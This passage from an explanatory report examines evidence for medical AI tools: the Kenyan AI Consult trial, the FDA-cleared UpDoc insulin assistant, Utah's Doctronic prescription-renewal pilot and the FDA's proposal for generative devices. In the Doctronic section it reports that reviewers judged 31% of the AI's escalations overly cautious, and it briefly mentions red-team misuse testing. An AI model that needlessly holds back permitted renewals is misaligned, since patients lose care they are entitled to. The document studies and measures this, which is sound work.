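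The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified.

A review of the tool's earlier version was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those, some or all of it ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk already present in the officer's notes. Follow-up found no patients hurt by the bad advice, but the officers were not reliably filtering it out.

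### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Errors in clinical notes are a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of patient outcomes. A surrogate is useful if changing it changes the outcome by a predictable amount. A surrogate that is only correlated with the outcome can mislead. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

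With AI Consult, changes in the notes might not reflect changes in care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then saw and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

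For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had never met them also rated the plans, using the notes and test results. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. Physicians who had met the same patients found errors in 93% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Laboratory tests gave no sign of better diagnosis. After the LLM's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections, and they missed about as many cases as before.

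The 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases with large expected harms or large changes between versions. The academic doctors may also have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where better-trained doctors might give more weight to harm many years away. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to be wary of ratings based on notes alone, which are the main evidence of better care in both Kenyan studies.

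The link between care and recovery is also weak in primary care. The first study's raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better eight days later. Most had infections or other complaints that clear up on their own, and many of the errors, like the metronidazole, made little difference to recovery. Other errors cause harm too late to be counted. For example, an infant with an undetected heart defect might seem well for longer than 14 days.

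Better care could raise the measured failure rate. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the drug they came for. A parent who leaves without an antibiotic may return sooner, and a return visit for unresolved symptoms could count as a treatment failure.

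Finally, advice can help only if the clinician acts on it. Unlike the first study, the trial offered no incentives to follow the alerts. Officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed.

### How large a trial would have to be

The trial was also too small to detect the benefit that one might reasonably expect. Its power is the chance that it would find a statistically significant difference if the tool really had a given effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For failure rates p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

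n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would mean one failure in five prevented,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300.

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group. Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs, because the sample-size formula has the square of the difference in its denominator.

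Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, just as safety prompts written from one template do. This clustering raises the required sample size further. Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per officer and increased the sample by half to account for clustering. The table applies the same increase.

| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per group, before clustering | Patients in both groups, with clustering | Officers needed |
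|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 | 77 |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | 52,000 | 580 |
| 1.74% | 42,600 | 128,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.87% | 176,000 | 528,000 | 5,900 |

The researchers planned for the first row, a halving of treatment failures. The last two rows show the failure rates that might be expected from the first study's results. If treatment errors caused every failure, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures, or a rate of 1.74%. If errors caused only half of the failures, the rate would be 1.87%. A trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting even a larger fall, to 1.6%.

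The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned, although the paper attributes the lack of precision partly to a lower rate than expected. The problem was the assumption that a tool which changes some prescriptions might prevent half of all failures.

Running the trial for longer at Penda would not have solved the problem. On the planning assumption, 90 patients of one officer provide as much information as 60 independent patients, and no number of that officer's patients could provide as much as 180. Penda's 103 officers could therefore never provide the equivalent of the 34,600 independent patients needed for the second row. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Under the same assumption, those people would have to come from many more clinics.

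### What a health system could decide

According to the trial's abstract, the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims go further than the data support. The trial found no sign of harm, but it could have missed a rare one. It did not show a reduction in treatment failure, but it did not rule one out either, and its best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Mateen, quoted by University of Birmingham, called the results "reassuring but also sobering".

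Supporters of AI Consult can cite better-rated notes and plans, a very low price, and an estimate that suggests some benefit. Skeptics can reply that the tool is supposed to benefit patients and nobody has shown that it does. Both can be right, and which argument should decide whether to use the tool depends on what it would cost and what it would replace.

Penda can reasonably keep using AI Consult. The model would cost about $16,000 a year at 4 cents a visit. If the trial's estimate is right, the tool would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year, though the plausible range runs from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. Staff time could change this calculation, because visits took about three minutes longer with the tool in the first study. In the trial, however, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

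A health ministry would have much less reason to cut training or supervision and rely on the tool instead, because that choice needs evidence of a real benefit. If it wanted to add the tool as an extra check, it could introduce it to hundreds of clinics in random order and compare hospitalizations and deaths between clinics that had the tool and those still waiting for it. This might include enough officers and patients to show whether the tool affects those outcomes, at much less cost than a separate trial.

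Hospitals in richer countries can rely less on these results. Richard Riley, one of the trial's statisticians, says researchers still need to test whether the findings hold where standards of care are already high. The hospital with the medication chatbot would need its own evidence, and pharmacists' ratings of the replies would be only a surrogate for patient outcomes.

### A trial of an old model

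GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, and the trial used a release from May 2025. The last patient enrolled in July 2025, and the journal received the paper that December and published it in June 2026. By then OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-5 models. The Nigerian study's results were also about an older model by the time they came out in January 2026. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a September 2024 version of o1-mini. Both studies were fast by medical standards, and MASAI took far longer.

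Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to do better. They may be right, but if a supplier could use this argument to discount every disappointing trial, no result would count against its product.

How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on what limited the benefit. In Kenya, the panel rated 92% of the red-alert advice as safe and appropriate, so a better model could improve that advice only a little. It might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, but officers could still ignore the alerts, and most patients would recover without them. The trial's main result may therefore hold up better than the model's age suggests. The safety findings are more likely to go out of date, because a new model could make different mistakes or raise so many alerts that officers stop reading them.

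Penda could check for this without repeating the trial. It could run a new model in shadow deployment, as it ran the software for the comparison group in the first study. The new model would check live notes while officers continued to see the old model's alerts, and physicians would then review the visits on which the two models disagreed. After the switch, Penda could keep tracking how often officers left red alerts unresolved.

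The tool would need a new trial if its function changed, because a trial of software that checks an officer's notes is weak evidence about software that writes them. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the research, told Michigan Public that future tools could draft notes or talk to patients directly.

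## An insulin assistant and prescription renewals: approval for narrow tasks

AI Consult had to comment on almost any complaint that brought a patient to a Kenyan clinic, and a trial with more than 9,000 patients could not settle whether it made them healthier. A developer can make that question easier to answer by giving the AI a narrower task. Two American systems with narrow tasks now talk directly to patients. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and Doctronic renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Neither went through its own clinical trial before coming into use. The FDA cleared UpDoc because it resembles an older device. Utah let Doctronic start with a physician checking every renewal, and plans to relax the checks in stages.

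### How the FDA cleared UpDoc

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The retinal screening system IDx-DR was the first of its kind and had no predicate, so its maker took a different route and ran a trial.

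UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, before publishing its August 2026 paper on generative devices. It classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. According to the company's summary, attached to the clearance letter, UpDoc differs from d-Nav mainly in that patients can report their data by voice or chat, and the software takes symptoms into account and can lock itself if a symptom calls for medical attention.

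The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability. Its only statement about clinical evidence is "No clinical testing was performed." FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds that patients and clinicians in the usability studies could carry out all critical tasks safely, but doesn't give the number of participants or any error rates.

There is a reasonable case for relying on d-Nav's record to judge UpDoc's dosing. If the two calculate doses in the same way, and d-Nav is safe, a new trial would mostly retest known arithmetic. The case is weaker for UpDoc's conversation with patients. Patients enter data into d-Nav with a keypad or from a glucose meter, so its record doesn't show how often software misunderstands a spoken report.

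Neither FDA document mentions an LLM. The LLM claim comes from UpDoc (2026), which announced on June 25 that it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, pointed out the same day that the company might mean a newer clearance that had not yet appeared in the FDA's database. Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, connect the announcement to the December clearance. They are probably right, since the device cleared in December already included a conversational agent. But the announcement also describes a platform that facilitates lab orders and coordinates care teams, and the December clearance covers only insulin instructions.

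### Fixed rules for the dose

UpDoc splits the work between a "conversation service" and a "clinical service". The conversation service talks to the patient and collects blood glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin doses actually taken. The clinical service works out the next dose from rules the patient's clinician chose in advance. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and how the dose should change. By default, no single change can exceed 20%, and the dose can go up only once every three to ten days.

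This split removes the hardest part of verifying an LLM. The dosing rules are deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose), so engineers can test them like the dose calculator in the first section. They could also prove that the software never exceeds the clinician's maximum. They don't need to define good medical advice, because a clinician has already decided what should happen for each set of readings.

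### The Stanford trial tested an earlier system

UpDoc's announcement cites a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 32 adults who needed to start or adjust once-daily insulin to two groups. Half received a smart speaker that asked for their blood sugar readings each day and told them their next dose. The other half kept a log, and their clinicians adjusted the dose as usual.

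| After eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached glucose target | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The result is impressive, but most of it probably comes from the frequent dose changes. Both groups saw a clinician 1.3 times on average, so people in usual care had few chances to get a new dose. No group used the same dosing rules without the voice interface, so the trial cannot show what the conversation contributed. Average glucose also rose in the usual-care group, which Nayak and colleagues say may have exaggerated the benefit.

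Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, the main danger of too much insulin. But only 16 people used the assistant, so the zero-failure upper bound on the rate is about 17%, or one patient in six.

The trial tested a different assistant from the one the FDA cleared. It ran on Amazon's Alexa, followed fixed rules throughout and contained no LLM. Sharif Vakili, a co-author who is now UpDoc's chief executive, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that it was an earlier research system and "wasn't UpDoc". The trial is good evidence for letting software adjust insulin within a clinician's rules, but it didn't test how accurately an LLM collects the facts those rules depend on.

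### When the model only collects facts

Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 20 units a day and sets a rule that raises the dose by 10% if the last three fasting readings average more than 130 mg/dL. The readings are 112, 118 and 109, an average of 113, so the dose should stay the same. But the patient also mentions a reading of 190 after dinner, and the LLM records 190 as the third fasting reading. The average becomes 140, and the software follows the clinician's rule exactly and raises the dose to 22 units.

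| What the patient reports | What the LLM records | What the rules then do |
|---|---|---|
| 109 this morning, 190 after dinner | Fasting reading of 190 | Raise a dose that was already right |
| Took "most of" the insulin | Full dose taken | Treat high readings as a sign that the full dose is too low |
| Sweaty and shaky at four in the morning | No symptoms | Continue as normal when they should lower the dose or lock |

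Innolitics also says the main risk is now that the model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place, rather than that it invents a dose. Errors can also happen when the system replies to the patient. A patient might hear "fifty" when the voice says "fifteen", or ask whether to take the whole dose on a day without breakfast and get an answer that isn't in the clinician's plan. Showing the dose on the screen would prevent the mishearing. If a glucose meter sends its readings directly to the app, the most important number doesn't pass through the LLM.

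The limits on each change contain a single mistake well. A patient on 20 units can gain at most 4 units from one wrong report. A mistake that recurs is more dangerous. If the LLM regularly records after-meal readings as fasting ones, the dose could rise by 20% every three days, and after five increases it would be

20 × 1.2^5 ≈ 50 units.

The clinician's maximum dose would eventually stop the rise, and a low reading or a reported symptom should reverse it sooner if the LLM records the reading or symptom correctly. UpDoc's summary describes an automatic clinician review after repeated decreases. For increases, it lists only the waiting time, the 20% cap and the maximum dose.

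Narrowing the LLM's task makes these errors much easier to count. If a patient reports a fasting reading of 109, a program can check whether the LLM recorded 109, and nobody has to judge the quality of a reply. A supplier could run 30,000 simulated reports overnight and, if the LLM recorded every one correctly, put an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the error rate. The simulated reports would still have to resemble real ones, with accents, kitchen noise and people who correct themselves mid-sentence.

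The hospital could divide the work of its medication chatbot in the same way. The LLM would only identify the drugs in a question, and a conventional interaction checker would supply a warning written by a pharmacist. If a patient asked "is advil ok w my blood thinner", the LLM should output ibuprofen and the blood thinner listed in the patient's record. But the chatbot could no longer help with most of what patients ask, such as whether a new tablet explains their tiredness.

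### Changes that need no new clearance

The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. UpDoc can make changes within five categories without a new submission, as long as each one passes tests that the plan sets in advance:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar;
- additional types of insulin;
- more dosing options, such as adjustments for meals;
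- the look and layout of the app, including new languages;
- new ways of entering the same data.

Every change must leave the dosing rules deterministic and pass every automated test, and data from a new source must match manual entries exactly. These conditions are strict for ordinary software, but they guarantee less for an LLM that records what patients say. One that recorded 1,000 test reports correctly could still make 30 errors a day if 10,000 patients checked in daily.

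Adding a language needs particular care. The plan mentions Spanish and Mandarin for instructions and the app's screens, but tests in English would be poor evidence of how well the system handles spoken reports in either language. Replacing the LLM is not among the five categories. A change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission, but the public documents do not name the model, so a hospital would have to ask UpDoc which model it uses and what happens when that model changes.

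Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians at the hospitals introducing the system still double-check it, because real use always brings surprises that did not appear in studies.

### Doctronic and the Utah agreement

Doctronic's AI has more discretion, because it judges whether a patient should stay on a drug. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, and it did so for Doctronic in an agreement signed in October 2025. The service opened to the public in January 2026. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it won't intervene.

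A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. It either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

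The company's main evidence beforehand was a study comparing its AI with physicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that this result helped persuade state officials to go ahead. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care also requires diagnosing and treating a new problem, such as a sore throat, whereas renewing a prescription for a blood pressure pill that someone has taken for six years requires checking whether anything has changed.

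### Three phases, and what 250 reviews can show

The pilot has three phases, set out in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
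3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on the first number. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients. The agreement itself sets the limit at 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Because it sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, a separate count for each class would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

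If physicians found no serious error among the 250 patients, the zero-failure bound would be

3/250 = 1.2%.

Suppose Doctronic later served 100,000 patients a year. If the first phase found no serious errors, that would still be compatible with serious errors for up to 1,200 of them. A second phase with no serious errors would bring the total to 1,250 patients and lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.24%, or 240 patients a year. In the third phase, physicians would review 5,000 to 10,000 cases a year, enough to lower the limit to between 0.03% and 0.06%. But at least nine out of ten errors would then reach patients without physician review.

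These limits apply to all patients together. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly across the roughly 190 drugs on the list, each drug would have only one or two patients, and in practice many would have none. If ten of the patients took a blood thinner and reviewers found no errors among them, that would rule out only error rates above about 26%. The limits also hold only if the AI stays the same, but the agreement provides for regular updates based on what the reviews find.

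The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. In an April reply to the licensing board, the state said only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with Legion, which runs a similar pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

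Staged release still has an advantage over the benchmarks and simulated patients of earlier sections. The test cases are real users' requests, and in the first phase a physician can stop a bad renewal before it does harm. The hospital could introduce its chatbot this way too, but it would need a larger first phase. At a million questions a year, 250 would arrive in a little over two hours. In 50 hours, pharmacists who spent a minute on each reply could check 3,000, enough for a bound of 1 in 1,000.

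### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes Doctronic's results for the first five months, which appeared in May. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers thought 69% of these escalations were right and 31% were overly cautious.

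The table gives the first physician's verdicts as numbers per 100 requests, assuming that the last two percentages apply to all the escalated cases.

| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renew | 66 |
| Renew | Get more information first | 6 |
| Escalate | Escalation was right | 19 |
| Escalate | Could have renewed | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives other findings from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its AI and its physicians, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities,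 although the state judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. For the second phase, the signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

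On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter calling for the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and they argued that a renewal is a clinical decision. A physician who renews a drug should reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that reassessment may spend years on the wrong treatment.

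The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That is a good answer about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board, urging it to press for stronger safeguards.

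A May 6 policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) discusses the medical objection in more detail. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but the AI usually has no access to the patient's health record. It may therefore miss declining kidney function in someone who takes metformin for diabetes, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. It may also miss that a hospital stopped the drug while the old prescription remained active.

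The office's main defense is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering physicians work through queues of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records would also exclude many people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These people may stop taking their medicine if they cannot renew it, which is also risky.

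The memo also acknowledges the strongest objection to the pilot, which is that the AI cannot talk to patients face to face, as a pharmacist can, or examine them, as an emergency doctor can. Past records matter most in long-term illness, which is the kind Doctronic handles. The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any decline.

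The office reasoned in part that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. Yet the same memo proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also asks for recent laboratory results before certain renewals of blood thinners and of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding, and a physician would take over if any answer was yes. They would also have to answer questions about new painkillers such as ibuprofen, which is itself on Doctronic's list. These rules are sensible, and software can enforce them without relying on the AI's judgment. But the need for them suggests that the original list was not as cautious as the office claimed.

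The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. Doctronic had told the press that its malpractice insurance covered the AI.

### Is a physician's agreement the right measure?

Physicians make these decisions now, so their agreement with the AI is a natural place to start. It also shows that the AI does more than approve every request. By the figures in the table, physicians would have renewed about 75% of requests at once, so they would have agreed with about 75% of the approvals from a system that always approved. They agreed with 91% of Doctronic's approvals.

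The share of doubtful requests the AI caught is a more useful measure of safety. Physicians would have held back about 25 of every 100 requests, and the AI escalated 19 of those, or roughly three-quarters. If a second physician's approval is treated as final, the AI missed only about two doubtful requests, and the share rises to 90%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. As with the sepsis model's alert threshold, that change would probably also let more doubtful requests through.

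The 97% figure is too high, because a second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's renewals. The two figures differ because of the counting rule, even though the quality of the AI's decisions is the same.

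Some disagreement is inevitable because physicians also disagree with one another, as the raters in the first Kenyan study often did. Nobody can tell whether 91% is poor or about as good as possible without knowing how often two physicians agree on the same renewal requests. The rate also counts every disagreement equally, although a needless question about an allergy pill matters far less than a missed bleed.

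The biggest weakness is that the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the physician wouldn't know about them either, and their agreement with the AI on a dangerous renewal would count as a success. UpDoc has the same problem because its rules depend on the facts the LLM records, but a tester can compare those facts with what the patient reported.

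A better test would use a random sample of renewal requests. For each one, two independent physicians would read the patient's full health record and decide separately whether to renew, before seeing the AI's answer. They would then grade the likely harm of any disagreement. This would cost much more per case than the current reviews, but a few hundred cases, with enough involving blood thinners and heart drugs, would reveal errors that reviews based on the AI's own notes cannot.

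Even that would not show whether patients do better. The state plans to track missed doses, safety and cost, but it would need a fair comparison group, because people who choose an AI renewal may differ from those who wait for a doctor. It has left most of these measurements to the later phases, when physicians will no longer check renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

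## The FDA's proposal for generative devices, and the British and European approaches

UpDoc could rely on an older device's record because fixed rules, not its language model, set the insulin dose. A chatbot whose language model generates its advice to patients has no such rules, and the FDA has not settled what evidence it would want for one. On August 18, 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with some ideas and 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, does not change policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

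The FDA is proposing a new approach because there are so many possible inputs that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as Digital Health Insights quotes the agency. Similarly, nobody tests a medical student on every patient they might meet. The FDA would therefore test a device's abilities, confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions, and keep checking it after launch.

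### Two axes of risk

How much evidence a maker needs would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing somebody to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

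According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks as high risk even though the software only supplies words. How independently the software acts doesn't determine the risk by itself either. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

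Suppose the hospital extends its medication chatbot to patients with chest pain, and a man types that his chest has felt tight since lunch. If the chatbot answers "Go to the emergency department now," it is directing him to act, and if it wrongly answers "it's probably indigestion," he could die. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the chatbot's position, because the FDA would judge what the output leads people to do. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because the position can shift when a conversation begins with general facts about heartburn and ends with advice to stay at home. The agency may also rank tools for patients higher than tools for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

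*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this scheme with the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The two match only partly, because independence affects whether somebody will catch a wrong output but not how often outputs are wrong, so testing is still needed to measure the error rate. Supervision helps only if the supervisor notices mistakes, and the Kenyan officers who used AI Consult did not reliably notice them.

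### Ten abilities to benchmark

The next step in the FDA's proposal is benchmarking, which means running many tests without patients. The agency lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit its device. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the chest-pain chatbot.

| Element | A test for chest pain |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | Does it send the man to emergency care promptly, without ten more questions? |
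| Staying within scope | Does it hold firm when he begs to hear that it's nothing, without refusing ordinary questions? |
| Handling uncertainty | Does it admit that it can't rule out a heart attack from text? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that nitroglycerin is dangerous with Viagra? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask about breathlessness before settling on indigestion? |
| Working with numbers | Does it question a reported pulse of 700? |
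| Communication | Can a frightened person with little schooling follow the advice? |
| Robustness | Does "an elephant on my chest" get the same advice, every time? |
| Performance across groups | Does it do as well for women, older people and speakers of other dialects? |
| Acting as an agent | If it can call an ambulance, does it notice when the call fails? |

The maker would have to test the finished product as patients will encounter it, not just the underlying model, and set its methods and pass marks beforehand. The FDA also asks whether independent organizations could run the tests or maintain the questions. A shared exam would let reviewers compare devices, and the organization holding it could keep the questions out of training data. Developers would still learn over time what kinds of questions it contains, so the organization would need to keep writing new questions.

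Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 chest-pain conversations a year, and 500 of those patients need emergency care. If it escalates all of 300 independent test emergencies, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate is 1%, which allows up to five missed emergencies a year. A chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would also pass this test, but it would cause 9,500 unnecessary trips a year. The FDA would count those trips as harm, so the benchmark also needs many cases of harmless chest pain.

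For questions without one right answer, the FDA suggests two possible comparators. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes them as a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters. Suppose the median triage nurse agrees with an expert panel on 85% of chest-pain cases and a chatbot agrees on 88%. The chatbot beats the nurse but still departs from the panel on 12% of cases. Its errors could also be more serious. If the nurse's are mostly needless hospital trips and the chatbot's include missed heart attacks, the chatbot is more dangerous even though it agrees with the panel more often.

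### Five ways to confirm it with patients

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only when real people use a device. The FDA's proposal therefore adds "clinical confirmation" and describes five ways to do it, each more rigorous and with more patient exposure than the last. It would not require a prospective study of every device.

A retrospective evaluation runs the device on past cases. The hospital could take old chest-pain calls from its telephone line, give the chatbot what each caller said, and check the medical records to see who had a heart attack. This is cheap, and the outcomes are real. But the callers were answering a nurse's questions, so if the chatbot would have asked something else, there is no record of how the caller would have answered.

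Shadow deployment, which Mass General Brigham used for the Epic sepsis model, has the same gap. It works well for software that reads a record. But a hidden chatbot that follows live calls can't ask the patient anything, so the hospital would learn how well it judges a nurse's conversation but not how well it runs its own. Collecting 300 emergencies this way would take about 6,000 calls, or seven months.

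Trained actors can answer whatever the chatbot asks, so they provide the first real test of the whole conversation. But they know the script, unlike real patients. In the Oxford study, even people with the full scenario in front of them left out symptoms, and a real patient in pain may leave out different ones.

Clinicians can also judge real cases, with or without knowing what the device advised. Patients would have to talk to the chatbot while a nurse watched, ready to step in. Cardiologists could later read the conversations and decide what the advice should have been. This is close to real use, but the nurse would prevent some of the harms that the hospital wants to count.

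A prospective study, perhaps a randomized trial, follows patients to see what happens to them. Suppose nurses miss 2% of the emergencies among chest-pain callers. Since one caller in 20 is an emergency, that is one missed emergency per 1,000 callers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one in 2,000, the trial would need

7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.0005) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

callers in each group. The hospital would need more than nine years to enroll them.

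Measuring needless trips takes far fewer callers. If nurses send 30% of the harmless cases to the emergency department and the chatbot sends 25%, about 1,300 callers in each group are enough to detect the difference. A trial of that size could show that the chatbot prevents many unnecessary visits, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the chatbot does so by missing heart attacks. The FDA acknowledges that some of these designs may lack the statistical power to measure the usual effectiveness outcomes, and it asks the public how to choose sample sizes.

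### When another model does the grading

Each of the thousands of open-ended replies has to be judged. The FDA would want graders to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, even if the grader "is itself an LLM". Innolitics, a consultancy, reads this as permission to use AI graders that are independent in this way. It suggests having people mark 1,000 reports and using those to prepare an AI grader for the other 9,000. The grader would pass only if auditors accepted more than 95% of its verdicts.

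Overall agreement is a poor standard when failures are rare. If ten of 10,000 replies were dangerous, a grader that approved everything would agree with human experts 99.9% of the time and catch none of the dangerous replies. The 1,000 replies marked by hand would contain about one dangerous reply, too few to reveal the problem.

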